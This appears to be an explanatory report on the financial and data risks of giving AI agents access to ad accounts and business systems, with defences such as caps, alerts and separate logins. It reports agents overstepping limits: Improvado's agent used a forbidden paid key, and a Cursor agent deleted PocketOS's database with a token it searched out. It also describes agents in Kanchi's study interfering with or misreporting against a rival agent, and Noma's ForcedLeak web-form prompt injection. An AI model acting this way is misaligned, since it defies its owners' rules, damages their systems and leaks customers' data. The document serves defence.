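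Accounts that pay by direct debit from European banks may get a temporary daily spending limit that lasts about eight weeks. Google's *About direct debit daily spending limits* says an advertiser can have it removed by replacing the bank account with a credit card, which takes up to five business days. Anyone with Admin or Billing access can edit the payment methods, so an intruder could start that process. Google emails the payments administrators about such changes, which gives them a chance to step in.

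A campaign's daily budget is an average, so Google can spend up to twice that amount on a single day and up to 30.4 times that amount in a month, according to PPC News Feed (2026). If an agent enters 5,000 dollars a day instead of 500, the campaign could spend 10,000 dollars on its first full day and 152,000 dollars in a month.

Since March 2026, Google has also tried to spend the full monthly amount when a campaign runs only on certain days. Suppose the shop's agent tries to save money by switching off weekend ads on a campaign with a budget of 100 dollars a day. The monthly ceiling remains 3,040 dollars, so Google may spend more on weekdays. To save money, the agent has to lower the budget as well.

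### What Google's MCP server can do

Google released its official MCP server in October 2025, on the 7th according to PPC Land. Digital Applied (2026) gives 28 April 2026, but the web address of Google's own announcement, which AdKit links to, confirms the October date. PPC Land's *Google explores MCP server for Ads API integration* reports that Google had considered broader uses when it surveyed developers in July 2025, including creating campaigns and uploading images.

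Google's setup page still described the server as read-only in October 2026 and listed three tools. One lists the accounts the user can access, another searches them for figures such as budgets and results, and the third describes the available data fields. The server was therefore read-only for about 13 months, until Google added the four minor write tools on 2 November, and it still can't pause a campaign.

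If the furniture shop's owner asks an agent on this server to reduce waste, the agent can find the sofa campaign and recommend stopping it, but she has to stop it herself. That gives her time to remember that sofa buyers take a week or two to decide. The new label tools could bypass this safeguard, because many advertisers use labels to tell their other software which campaigns to act on. If an agent labels a campaign "pause this weekend", a program that looks for that label may pause it.

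An agent with read-only access can still leak data, and one that uses an agency's manager account can search every client's data. The server's documentation, reproduced in Glama's *Google Ads MCP Server*, warns that the server will expose the user's data to any agent connected to it.

### Why those limits don't bind other connectors

The Google Ads API has a single scope, so other software can use the same kind of credentials to make changes that the MCP server has no tool for. Google recommends pairing the server with its Developer Assistant, a plugin that writes code for the API, including code that changes accounts. An agent that can run this code on a computer where the credentials are stored could change a budget without using the server.

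Third-party connectors offer the missing tools. The *Google Ads MCP Server* on PyPI can create, pause and restart campaigns. It creates them paused, but the agent also has a tool for starting them, as on X and Meta. Another connector, listed by Glama, makes only a trial run unless the tool call includes two settings, one to turn off the trial and one to confirm the change. Since the model fills in the tool call, a mistaken agent may be able to confirm its own mistake. It is safer to switch off the write tools with a line in the connector's configuration file, which works as long as the agent can't edit that file.

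Similar names can also mislead people. Automation Switch's *Google Ads MCP* (2026) says Google's official server can change campaigns and budgets, but the installation command it gives fetches a JavaScript package. Google's server is a Python program that users install from Google's own code repository, so Automation Switch may have confused two programs. An advertiser who followed its instructions could install a connector with write access while believing it to be Google's.

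On 31 August, Google (2026) banned shared intermediaries, which pass many customers' requests to Google Ads through one connection. It warned that they could leak one customer's data to another, and that blocking one abusive customer could mean blocking everyone. Meta advertisers had already run into the second problem when Meta flagged a shared app. PPC Land quotes the policy as naming hosted MCP servers among the banned services, although developers can ask Google to approve an exception.

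The ban still allows some agents to spend, because it exempts a company's own automation and open-source tools that users download and connect with their own credentials. These exceptions are reasonable, since an advertiser is entitled to automate its own account. But the policy controls only who connects and with what tools, so advertisers have to set their own spending limits.

### What scripts and change logs leave out

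In 2012, Google introduced scripts, short programs that run inside Google Ads on a schedule. A script can lower bids overnight or pause ads for sold-out products unattended. Vallaeys's script that stopped without an error message shows a weakness in this arrangement. A change log doesn't record changes that should have happened but didn't. If the shop's agent loses its connection on Friday, ads for sold-out sofas will run all weekend with no sign of a problem in the log. A separate program should check every morning for a report from the agent and alert the owner if none has arrived.

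Google's *About change history* describes a two-year log of what changed, when, and usually who changed it. Minkoff used the times to reconstruct the whole attack. Agents are harder to trace because their changes can appear under the owner's email address. Google says that changes made through the API may instead appear under "Google Ads API" or the name of a tool. Giving the agent a separate login would help distinguish its changes from the owner's.

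Google says the log sometimes omits changes to account-level settings and changes made by Google's own representatives. The log also shows limited detail for very large edits, and Google recommends keeping each one below 2,000 items. An agent could exceed that in a single request by editing every keyword in a large account. Because the log covers only changes, it won't show that an agent has read and copied a client's figures.

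Even a complete change log doesn't show why anyone made a change. When a script made it, the owner can usually work out the reason from the code. If the code pauses any campaign that has spent 500 dollars in 30 days without a sale, she can check the figures and judge whether the rule was sensible. An agent has no such fixed rule and may respond differently to the same request on another day, so running it again won't reliably show why it paused the sofa campaign.

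A decision log records the agent's reasons at the time it acts. For the sofa campaign, the change log would show only that somebody paused it at 9:12 on Monday. The decision log would also show the owner's request to reduce waste, the $3,000 spent, the small number of sales and the seven-day period the agent examined. The owner could then see that seven days was too short.

Google Ads requires an administrator to write a justification before removing a user, but not before pausing a campaign. The August policy requires approved intermediaries to keep logs that cannot be altered and that link each automated action to an advertiser, but the logs do not have to record the reason for the action.

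The connector should save the request, the data the agent received and the tool calls it made alongside the agent's own explanation, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice. It should store these records outside the ad account, where neither the agent nor an intruder can edit them. AdExchanger reports that some account thieves erased the campaign and reporting data before they left.

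## Two cases of runaway spending

A business can lose money quickly without an intruder. At the software company Improvado, an AI agent spent $1,768 overnight, none of it on ads, using a key the company had told it not to use. In April 2023, Meta's own software spent $60,000 of one advertiser's money on ads before nine on a Sunday morning, with no outside agent involved. In both cases, the loss depended on how high the nearest limit was and how long people took to notice.

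### An agent that used a forbidden key

Improvado, which sells marketing data software, was testing how well its agents handled multi-step customer-service tasks. It ran the models through a subscription it already paid for, so extra test runs should have cost nothing. The agent's computer also held an API key, a code that identifies a paying customer to an online service. The key gave access to the same models, but every call cost money. One line in the agent's standing instructions told it not to use the key.

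One night, the agent couldn't finish a run using the subscription, so it rewrote the test program to call the models with the forbidden key and carried on. By morning it had spent $1,768 on model usage, not advertising. Five runs cost $4,167 in all, 94 percent of that month's spending on the key.

The agent overreached without being attacked, and OWASP would class this as excessive agency. It broke an explicit instruction in order to reach its goal, so Improvado's description of it as "obedient" is too generous. The case supports Vallaeys's warning about limits written into prompts.

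Improvado blames four failures of its own. The agent could read the key, which was in a settings file on the same computer. The key had no spending cap, so the agent could have used up the account's whole balance. The company had also let 161 scripts share the key, and it had no alert for a jump in spending.

The missing cap and alert probably did most to increase the bill. Improvado gives $40 per task as an example of a good cap, which would have limited the five runs to $200 if each counted as one task. A cap on each call would have helped less, because the cost came from a great many calls. Without an alert, the company found out from a bill. It doesn't say how long that took, but it reports average spending of about $278 a day during the spike, and at that rate it would take 15 days to spend $4,167.

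Sharing the key added little to this bill, since everything else on the key cost only about $270 that month. It did harm afterwards, when staff had to work out from logs and calendars which script had spent the money. A shared key is also hard to switch off in an emergency, because every script that depends on it stops too.

Improvado then removed the key from the settings file, and spending fell by 99.4 percent, to under $2 a day. Part of that drop would have happened anyway once the tests ended. But without the key, the next agent that gets stuck will have no paid option to fall back on, so its test will fail at almost no cost.

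The same remedy works only partly for an ad account, because an agent that manages ads needs access to the account. The agent's owner can remove keys for other services from the agent's computer. She can also follow Improvado's advice to have a separate program hold the key and make calls for the agent, so the agent can't bypass its connector. But that program would still pass on a mistaken budget increase unless it also checked the amount.

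Nobody outside Improvado has confirmed the figures, and the company has a commercial interest in the story because its article invites readers to discuss "enforced spend limits" with its sales staff. The figures are not unusual, though. Fortune (2026) interviewed a chief executive whose agent ran up about $1,000 in a weekend.

### Meta's overspending fault of April 2023

On Sunday 23 April 2023, three years before Meta opened its ad accounts to outside agents, Meta's own software overspent for thousands of advertisers within a few hours. AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta's Overspending Glitch* describes one advertiser who usually spent $2,000 to $3,000 on a Sunday and had a daily cap of $50,000. By 9 a.m. that day, the software had spent $60,000 of his money and brought almost no visits to his website.

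He had a reason for setting the daily cap so high. Many Meta advertisers control their spending with a cost cap, the most they will pay for each sale. A shop with a cost cap of $20.80 buys ads only where Meta expects to find customers at that price, and there are usually few such customers. The shop therefore spends far less than its daily cap, which it can set high in case a celebrity mentions its products. According to AdExchanger, the daily cap can be 10 to 20 times what the advertiser expects to spend.

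That Sunday, Meta stopped applying the cost caps, and its bidding system paid very high prices for nearly worthless ad space. Meta's sales staff told four advertisers that a tool that steers people between websites and apps had partly caused the fault. In public, Meta mentioned only a "technical issue in our automated systems", as quoted in Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*. MediaPost's *Advertisers Advised To Pursue Meta For Refunds For Delivery, Overspend Glitch* says that companies with cost caps were unaffected, but AdExchanger's account is more convincing because AdExchanger saw spending data from an advertiser with a cap.

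The daily caps still limited spending, but only approximately. Meta's rules then allowed it to exceed a daily budget by 25 percent, and $60,000 is 20 percent over $50,000. Search Engine Land's *A catastrophic Meta bug caused overspending, higher-than-average CPA’s* included early reports of accounts that spent four times their daily budget, but the cases with detailed figures stay within the 25 percent. AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn’t) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error* describes a woman who sells homemade clothes and normally spent $50 to $150 on a Sunday. Her daily cap was $10,000, and Meta charged her $12,500.

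Advertisers had set the daily cap high because they trusted the cost cap, so the two caps were not independent safeguards. When the cost cap failed, the daily cap stopped spending only at an amount they had never expected to reach. An agent could cause the same failure by removing a campaign's cost cap without changing its budget, and an alert triggered only by budget changes would not detect it.

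A daily cap of $5,000 would have limited the first advertiser's bill to $6,250. The same cap could have stopped the clothes seller's ads on the few days when she spent more than $5,000 and sold plenty. She could set the cap at $1,000 and raise it by hand when sales are strong, though she might lose a few hours of sales.

Refunds were slow and partial. Meta's representatives told six agency executives to expect half to two-thirds of the day's spending back, probably as credit for more Meta ads. That would leave the advertiser who lost $60,000 still $20,000 to $30,000 short. Payments began on 12 May, in amounts that advertisers couldn't explain. Meta rejected the clothes seller's first request, which gave little beyond the total, and she borrowed to cover the gap. AdExchanger's *Meta Has Lost The Pulse Of Its Customer Base* adds that Meta hadn't notified the affected advertisers directly, so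 some may never have asked for refunds.

Meta also argued that its rules allowed it to spend 125 percent of a daily budget. An advertiser whose agent raised a budget by mistake would probably have a weaker claim than these advertisers did, because Meta would only have carried out a valid request.

*Meta’s ‘set it and forget it’ AI ad tools are misfiring* (The Verge, 2024) reports a similar fault. An agency says that on 14 February 2024 Meta's automated shopping campaigns spent about 75 percent of two clients' daily budgets within a couple of hours. Meta refunded the agency almost a month later. The agency says the campaigns also exceeded its cost caps on several later occasions.

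### A bound on the loss

Once something goes wrong, a business can't spend more than the amount left under its cap. It also can't spend more than the spending rate multiplied by the time it takes to detect the problem and stop it. The smaller of these two amounts is an upper bound:

spending ≤ min(remaining cap, rate × time to detect and stop)

The excess is the total spent minus what the business would have spent anyway. For the advertiser who lost $60,000, the cap was effectively $62,500. AdExchanger's *More Than A Bug?* reports that the fault lasted from about 2 to 8 a.m. Eastern time, so he lost roughly $10,000 an hour. If somebody had stopped the ads within two hours, he would have lost about $20,000.

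Suppose an agent raises the daily budget of each of 20 campaigns from $100 to $1,000 at 6 p.m. on Friday, and the owner notices at 9 a.m. on Monday, 2.625 days later. If the platform spends the budgets evenly, the campaigns cost 20 × $1,000 × 2.625 = $52,500 over that time. At the old budgets they would have cost $5,250.

| Limit | Spending from Friday evening to Monday morning | Excess |
|---|---|---|
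| None | $52,500 | $47,250 |
| Cap of $10,000 on the whole account | $10,000 | $4,750 |
| Alert, with the old budgets restored within two hours | $6,750 | $1,500 |

The cap costs more than the $4,750 in its row, because that figure excludes sales lost while the ads are off. The account reaches $10,000 at six on Saturday morning, and all 20 campaigns then stop for 51 hours. With the alert, the ads run normally for the rest of the weekend.

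But the alert works only if the money is spent slowly enough for somebody to react. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) relays a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. A financial company's accounting agent met a corrupted entry and kept trying to fix it, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000. Churchill's account is third-hand, but if its figures are right, a two-hour alert would have come too late, while a $10,000 cap would have stopped the agent in about 12 minutes.

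### How far platforms can exceed a daily budget

Assuming equal spending each day is unrealistic, because other platforms, like Google, treat a daily budget as an average. The weekend could therefore cost far more than $52,500.

Google usually limits a day's spending to twice the daily budget. If the budget changes during the day, the limit is twice the highest budget set that day, according to Google's *How budget changes take effect*. OpenAI's *Daily budgets* gives the same rule for ads in ChatGPT, plus a weekly limit that OpenAI recalculates from the moment of the change. Meta's *Ad Set Budget Sharing* says Meta can exceed a daily budget by 75 percent, while Meta's *Budgets*, updated a month later, still says 25 percent. This is probably because Meta introduced the higher figure in some accounts before others, as Jon Loomer's *Updates to Meta Ads Budgeting* suggests.

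| Platform | Most that a campaign can spend in a day | Longer limit | Ceiling for the 20 campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Twice the daily budget | New budget × days left in the month | $160,000 |
| Meta | 1.75 times the daily budget | Seven times the daily budget per week | $140,000 |
| ChatGPT | Twice the daily budget | Seven times the daily budget per week, prorated after a change | $105,000 |

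Spending would reach these ceilings only if each campaign used its full allowance on all four dates, including all of Monday's before 9 a.m. The figures for Google and Meta include what the campaigns had already spent on Friday, and Google's applies only if at least eight days of the month remain. Most campaigns would spend far less, because the number of people who can be shown sofa ads over a weekend is limited. But in April 2023, one online shop's $13,000 budget on Meta was spent in three hours.

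Fast spending also makes the two-hour alert less effective. If Google spent each campaign's full Friday allowance by 8 p.m., the 20 campaigns could cost up to $40,000 before anyone stopped them. The $10,000 cap would still work.

An owner who catches the error on Friday evening should pause the campaigns until midnight instead of only lowering their budgets. Google keeps the day's limit at twice the highest budget set that day, so a campaign she has put back to $100 could still cost $2,000.

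### Caps that the agent can't change

The $10,000 cap in the example has to cover the whole account, and many built-in limits don't. Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget* says advertisers can't turn a daily budget into a strict daily cap or set a fixed monthly budget. Advertisers still don't pay more than the looser limits Google sets, since its *About spending limits* says Google will pay for any ads beyond them.

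Google offers a hard cap for single campaigns, called a campaign total budget, which covers 3 to 90 days. If each of the 20 campaigns had a total budget of $700 for the week, together they couldn't spend more than $14,000. The owner would have to create new campaigns to use it. She would also give up the daily limit, so Google could spend most of a week's money in one day. An agent with permission to edit budgets might be able to raise the total.

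Meta's account spending limit is broad enough, but it is a running total that doesn't reset each month, as the advertising software company Plai explains to its customers. Runaway spending can therefore use up whatever remains under the limit. An owner who sets a limit of $100,000 in January to last the year has almost no protection that month. She would be safer raising the limit by a week's budget at a time.

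Software can also change this limit through Meta's API. According to Meta's *Ad Account*, one setting deletes the limit, and another resets the amount spent to zero. An agent that writes its own code and has a suitable token could remove the limit. A prepaid balance without automatic top-ups is harder to get around, as long as the agent can't reach the payment method. A low limit on the business's card helps less if the platform bills after the ads have run, because the business may still owe the money.

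The programmer Willison (2026) argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that services which charge by use should stop at a fixed amount unless the customer opts out. A warning email does little to help a customer who is asleep when it arrives. He notes that Google Cloud introduced spending caps in July 2026 and Amazon's cloud service followed in September, at first for a limited number of customers. These caps apply to computing and don't limit spending on ads.

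Willison expects that most businesses would rather have a service stop working than get a surprise bill for $10,000. This preference is less obvious in advertising, where a campaign that stops may have been earning more than it cost. But an advertiser can set a spending cap at a few times the normal amount, which allows for higher spending on a good weekend and still stops a tenfold error.

### Alerts on the rate of spending

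Many businesses set an alert on total monthly spending, which can fire far too late. Suppose the 20 campaigns normally cost $60,000 in a 30-day month, and the owner asks for a warning at 80 percent of that. If the agent makes its mistake on Friday the 5th, with $9,500 already spent, the warning arrives at about four on Sunday afternoon, after the campaigns have spent another $38,500.

Improvado recommends comparing each hour's spending with the normal rate for that key, and suggests three times that rate as the alert threshold. The 20 campaigns normally spend about $83 an hour, so the alert would fire at $250. After the agent's change they spend about $833 an hour, so the alert fires as soon as the first hour's figures arrive. Any delay in the platform's reports counts towards the two hours.

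A real surge in demand also triggers this alert. If an influencer praises the clothes seller's work, her spending might rise fiftyfold while orders rise too. A rule that also used sales figures could distinguish this from runaway spending for her, but not for the furniture shop, whose customers take a week or two to decide. Website visits are a quicker sign. In April 2023, a large bill with hardly any visitors would have shown within an hour that something was wrong.

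Someone also has to respond to the alert. If it reaches the owner's work email on Friday evening, it may go unread until Monday, and the loss is then the same as with no alert. She can send it to a phone that someone will answer, or have a separate program pause the campaigns if nobody replies within an hour. The program needs its own login, and the agent shouldn't be able to switch the campaigns back on.

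## The deletion of PocketOS's database and the harm of stopped campaigns

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and cost nothing, so no spending cap could have limited the damage. An agent with write access to an ad account can do the same kind of harm by stopping or deleting campaigns.

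### What happened at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor is another company's product, although Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says that Anthropic operates it. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When a login detail didn't match, he says, the agent deleted a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway to fix the problem.

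The agent needed a token for this, so it searched until it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other action in the Railway account. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the volume holding the live customer data. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This explanation fits the events, although a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence.

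Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules both prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless a user asked for them. The agent ignored them, as Improvado's agent had ignored the line about the paid key. Crane blames Cursor, but he doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask him before running commands, which would have given him a chance to refuse.

Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's reply to the incident. But the API deleted volumes at once, because customers' automated programs relied on it to carry out any valid request. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. Crane also wants a confirmation step, and suggests typing the volume's name or answering a text message. An agent can type a name, so of the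 two, only the text message would have stopped this agent.

Crane says every Railway token has unlimited power, but Abdelwahab says Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS had the broadest kind. He concedes that the steps for creating a token steered users towards the broadest kind. But a narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. The domains probably belonged to the live system, and a token limited to that environment could still have deleted its storage unless Railway also limited which actions the token allowed.

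Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which leaves no long-lived token on the user's computer. That is good advice, but PocketOS's agent never used the server. If a customer switches to it but leaves an old token in a forgotten file, an agent could still find and use that token.

The deletion also erased the backups. Railway's *Backups* warns customers that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

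Railway also kept off-site disaster backups, and by 27 April it had recovered the data, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Other customers couldn't count on such a recovery. In *Production PostgreSQL data loss, need recovery assistance*, nouvic (2026) asked Railway's forum for help with a database lost at about the same time and was told that Railway offered no infrastructure-level snapshots. Railway now documents an optional service that keeps about four weeks of recoverable data in separate storage.

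An ad account has the same weakness when the agent's token permits more than its task requires. Google, for example, uses a single scope for its whole Ads API. Deleting a campaign usually destroys fewer records, since Google and Meta keep its past results. But neither company's instructions for deleting campaigns mention a period in which the owner can reverse the deletion.

### Which changes an owner can reverse

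| Action | Reversible? | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a campaign | Easily | Switch it back on, along with anything paused separately inside it |
| Pause for a week or more, or make a major edit | At a cost | Wait while the platform's bidding software learns again |
| Remove an administrator | At a cost | Have a remaining administrator invite the person again, or ask the platform for help |
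| Delete a campaign | No | Build a new one |
| Delete a Meta audience | No | Rebuild the audience and replace the ads that used it |

Pauses can be complicated to undo. According to Google's *Enable, pause, or remove a campaign*, a paused campaign keeps its settings and history, but resuming it doesn't restart ad groups or keywords that somebody paused individually. Suppose the furniture shop's owner had paused five ad groups on purpose and her agent then paused the other 40. To undo the agent's work, she has to use the change history to find which 40 to restart.

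According to Meta's *Manage Your Ad Object's Status*, pausing a campaign also pauses the ads in it, but a campaign still counts as active after an agent pauses every ad in it. An owner who looks only at her list of campaigns will see nothing wrong, so a monitoring program should check whether people are seeing the ads. Apple's *Activate, pause, or remove campaigns* warns that ads may keep running and spending for up to a few hours after a pause, and an owner trying to stop an overspend has to allow for that delay.

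A longer interruption can undo a campaign's learned optimisation. The platforms' bidding software uses past sales to estimate how much each viewer is worth, and it needs fresh results after a disruption. Google's *Duration of the learning period for campaigns and what affects it* says a reactivated bidding strategy can take up to about 50 conversions (sales or other desired results) or three conversion cycles to adjust. If sofa buyers take two weeks to decide, three cycles last six weeks, while a shop selling phone cases might be back to normal in days.

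Meta sends an ad set back into its learning phase after what its *Ad Campaign Learning Stage Info* calls a "significant edit". Smartly, an advertising software company, says that new targeting, new ads or a new goal restarts the phase, as does a pause of seven days or longer. If so, a mistaken pause over a weekend would do no lasting harm to the bidding, but one that lasted through the owner's two-week holiday would. Smartly also calls the learning label in Ads Manager "largely cosmetic", so a reset may do less harm than the label suggests. Meta records the time of each ad set's last significant edit, and a separate program could use this to warn the owner when an agent has caused one.

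Deletion is final on both platforms. The owner of a deleted Google campaign can copy its settings into a new one, and Google says data from earlier campaigns can shorten the new learning period. On Meta, an agent might archive a campaign instead of deleting it, but Meta's documents conflict on whether archiving can be undone. *Ad Campaign Management*, updated in March 2026, says an archived campaign can easily go back to active. The status guide, updated four months earlier, says an archived campaign can only be changed to deleted. An owner should treat archiving as permanent until she has tried reversing it on a campaign she doesn't need.

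According to Meta's *Custom Audience*, deleting an audience stops the ads that use it, and the advertiser can't restart any ad that used it in the past. If the furniture shop's agent deletes a list of past customers to tidy up, the owner can upload the list again, but she also has to replace the ads. Meta may refuse to delete an audience if the advertiser has built a lookalike audience (people who resemble those on the list) from it. This happens to protect some lists, but an agent could delete the lookalike first.

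The damage is easier to undo when one account only stops sharing an audience with another. Google says campaigns that target that audience stop, and that sharing it again is one remedy. An agency that shares one audience with many clients could still stop ads in all their accounts with a single change.

A removed administrator is easy to restore if two honest administrators remain on a Google account, because one can invite their colleague back and the other can approve the request. If an intruder has removed everyone, the owner depends on Google's support staff, and Reva Minkoff's agency needed just over a week to get back in.

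### What a paused campaign costs

The main cost of a pause is usually the sales lost in the meantime. Suppose the agent pauses the shop's brand campaign, which shows ads to people who search for the shop by name. The shop sells 40,000 dollars' worth of furniture a day, 30 percent of those sales depend on the ads, its margin is 40 percent, and the ads cost 2,000 dollars a day:

daily loss = sales × share that depends on the ads × margin − cost of the ads

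= $40,000 × 0.30 × 0.40 − $2,000 = $2,800

The pause lasts 2.625 days, from Friday evening to Monday morning, and costs $7,350. The bound on runaway spending doesn't apply because spending has fallen, and an alert set at three times the normal rate will never fire. The shop needs a second alert for spending that is too low. This campaign normally spends about $83 an hour, so an hour or two at zero in the middle of the day is a clear sign that something has stopped it.

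The answer depends heavily on the 30 percent figure. At 12.5 percent, the shop would save as much on ads as it lost in margin, and at any lower figure the agent's pause would leave the shop with more money.

The best-known experiment on brand ads suggests a figure far below 12.5 percent. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) describes how eBay stopped advertising on searches for its own name on some search engines. About 99.5 percent of the clicks it gave up came back through the unpaid results. If only 0.5 percent of the furniture shop's sales depended on its brand ads, a pause would cost $80 in margin and save $2,000 a day.

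But almost everyone who searches for "eBay" wants eBay, and a local furniture shop's customers are easier to lure away. Simonov, Nosko and Rao studied thousands of brands on Bing in *Competition and Crowd-Out for Brand Keywords in Sponsored Search* (2018). When no competitor advertised on a brand's name, the brand's own ads added only a few percent to its traffic. When competitors advertised on the name and the brand did not, the competitors could take roughly 20 to 40% of the clicks.

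Those figures are shares of clicks on searches for the brand, not of all sales. If half of the shop's sales begin with a search for its name and competitors would take 30 percent of those, 15 percent of all sales depend on the ads and the pause costs $400 a day. Even if competitors took 40 percent, three-quarters of the shop's sales would have to begin with such a search for the original figure of 30 percent of all sales to hold. A loss of $2,800 a day is possible but probably near the top of the range.

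An agent that pauses a brand campaign may therefore be right, but the owner can't tell from the account's own figures, because the platform credits an ad with a sale even if the buyer would otherwise have clicked the free link just below it. She can find out by pausing the campaign in a few regions for several weeks and comparing sales there with sales elsewhere. This test is worth running before she gives an agent permission to pause anything, since the agent would otherwise be guessing.

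The eBay result also doesn't justify pausing ads on ordinary searches such as "grey corner sofa". Blake, Nosko and Tadelis found that these ads did little to change what eBay's regular customers bought but brought in new and infrequent ones. Few people buy a sofa every year, so most of the furniture shop's customers are probably new or infrequent.

### Agents that act outside their assignment

An advertising agency faces a further risk if several agents share its manager login. The agent working for one client can pause another client's campaigns, and the platform will accept the change as valid. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026), a November study of eight models, tested when agents make changes like this. Each trial put two copies of the same model in a simulated workplace and gave each a written assignment. The software let each agent change the other's work, although that work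 was outside its own assignment.

In the main experiment, two agents competed for a limited number of machines, and each had to get a software release through a series of checks before a deadline. An agent could set the other back only by interfering with its release, for instance by cancelling one of its jobs. Kanchi varied whether the agents' rewards depended on beating each other, whether an agent's list of available actions included interference, and whether the agent was told what interference would achieve.

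The competitive reward was 50 points plus half the difference between the two agents' scores. If an agent was going to score 0 and the other 100, its reward would be 0. If it cancelled the other agent's work, both would score 0 and its reward would rise to 50.

No agent interfered when the list didn't include interference, even though the tool for it was always available. The table shows how many of the 52 trials had interference when the list did include it.

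| Reward | Benefit of interfering stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result only | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result only | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 smaller-scale trials. In one version of those trials, Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each interfered nine times out of ten. The newer models mostly cited harm and fairness as their reasons for refusing, and only about 28 percent of their refusals mentioned whose work it was. At an agency, an agent that thinks it is helping might therefore still pause another client's campaign because it considers the campaign wasteful. Kanchi adds that Opus 5.5 may have behaved well partly because it suspected a test.

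The agent that started behind never finished its own release in any of 1,247 trials, although Kanchi showed by simulation that an agent playing perfectly could have finished without interfering. It therefore had little to lose by interfering. The experiment's interference rates show that heavy pressure can lead agents to interfere, but they are weak evidence of how often agents do so in ordinary work.

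Kanchi then tested two defences in a second simulation, where each agent had to resolve a security incident before a deadline that both could meet. The first was an ordinary program that rejected any request to change the other agent's incident. Without it, Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 27 of 40 trials and DeepSeek in 24, and the other agent missed its deadline in 15 and 14 trials, respectively. The program reduced both interference and missed deadlines to zero. The second defence, a smaller model that judged each request before it ran, did almost as well, with one missed deadline.

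In that trial, one agent exaggerated the severity of its own incident to take a place the two agents shared. Neither defence could catch this, because the agent changed only what it was assigned.

An agency's simplest remedy is to give each client's agent a separate login. An agency's list of clients changes far more slowly than the hourly assignments that, Kanchi argues, prevent companies from matching permissions to tasks. If the agents must share a login, the connector can compare the account number in each tool call with the agent's assignment. The agency should also set goals such as "increase this shop's profit" rather than "outrank the other furniture shop", particularly when the other shop is also its client.

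Keeping other clients' campaigns out of an agent's instructions may also help, since no agent in the main experiment interfered unless the option was listed. But this is a weak safeguard on its own. In one of Kanchi's smaller tests, GLM-5 interfered in one of ten trials even though the option wasn't listed, and PocketOS's agent went looking for the Railway token even though nobody had listed it.

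Even with separate logins, one client's agent can hurt another client. If the agency has two furniture shops as clients, the first shop's agent could start bidding on the second shop's name. A check on account numbers would allow the change because the agent would be working only in its own client's account. The second shop could then lose customers even though no one had touched its campaigns. The agency could prevent this by having the connector reject its other clients' names as keywords.

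## Data theft through AI agents connected to Salesforce

Someone can copy a business's customer records without changing anything in the account, so the business may not notice as soon as it would if its database disappeared. Two cases from 2025 show how this can happen to customers of Salesforce, which sells customer databases and AI agents that work with them. In August, thieves used access tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat tool, to copy data from hundreds of companies. In September, the security company Noma Security announced that a stranger could have extracted customer data through a Salesforce agent by filling in a web form. Noma's attack, named ForcedLeak, depended on deceiving a language model, but the Drift thieves didn't need to do that.

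### ForcedLeak

Companies use Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, to let employees ask questions about customer records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's website and saves each entry in the database as a lead, or possible customer. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) explains how Noma combined the two.

The attacker submits the form with an instruction hidden in the description field, which accepts long text. Nothing happens until an employee asks the agent to deal with the new lead. The agent reads the description and follows both the employee's request and the attacker's instruction. It looks up data about other leads, such as their email addresses, and generates a request for an image on the attacker's server. The image's web address contains the data, so the request sends the data to the attacker.

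Salesforce had a safeguard against that last step, a list of the web domains its pages could contact. But the registration of one listed domain had lapsed, so anyone could buy it for five dollars, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Noma says the theft "would have been impossible" without a way past the list. The safeguard failed because Salesforce hadn't kept the list up to date, and a more elaborate list would also have failed if it were maintained as poorly.

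The agent was a confused deputy because it could read the database, while the attacker could only add text to it through the form. Noma also says the limits on the agent's lookups were too loose. An agent rarely needs other people's email addresses to process one lead.

ForcedLeak scored 9.4 out of 10 on the standard severity scale for software flaws, up from an initial 9.1. The score measures how easily the flaw could be exploited and how much damage that could do, not whether anyone has exploited it. Noma demonstrated the attack but didn't report any real thefts. Noma sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from alarming findings, but Salesforce took the flaw seriously enough to change its product.

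Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce took back the lapsed domain, and on 8 September it began blocking agents from sending output to any address not on a list of trusted ones. Each customer's administrators must add the outside domains their agents need, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. A customer could recreate the original problem by leaving a supplier's domain on the list after the supplier lets its registration lapse.

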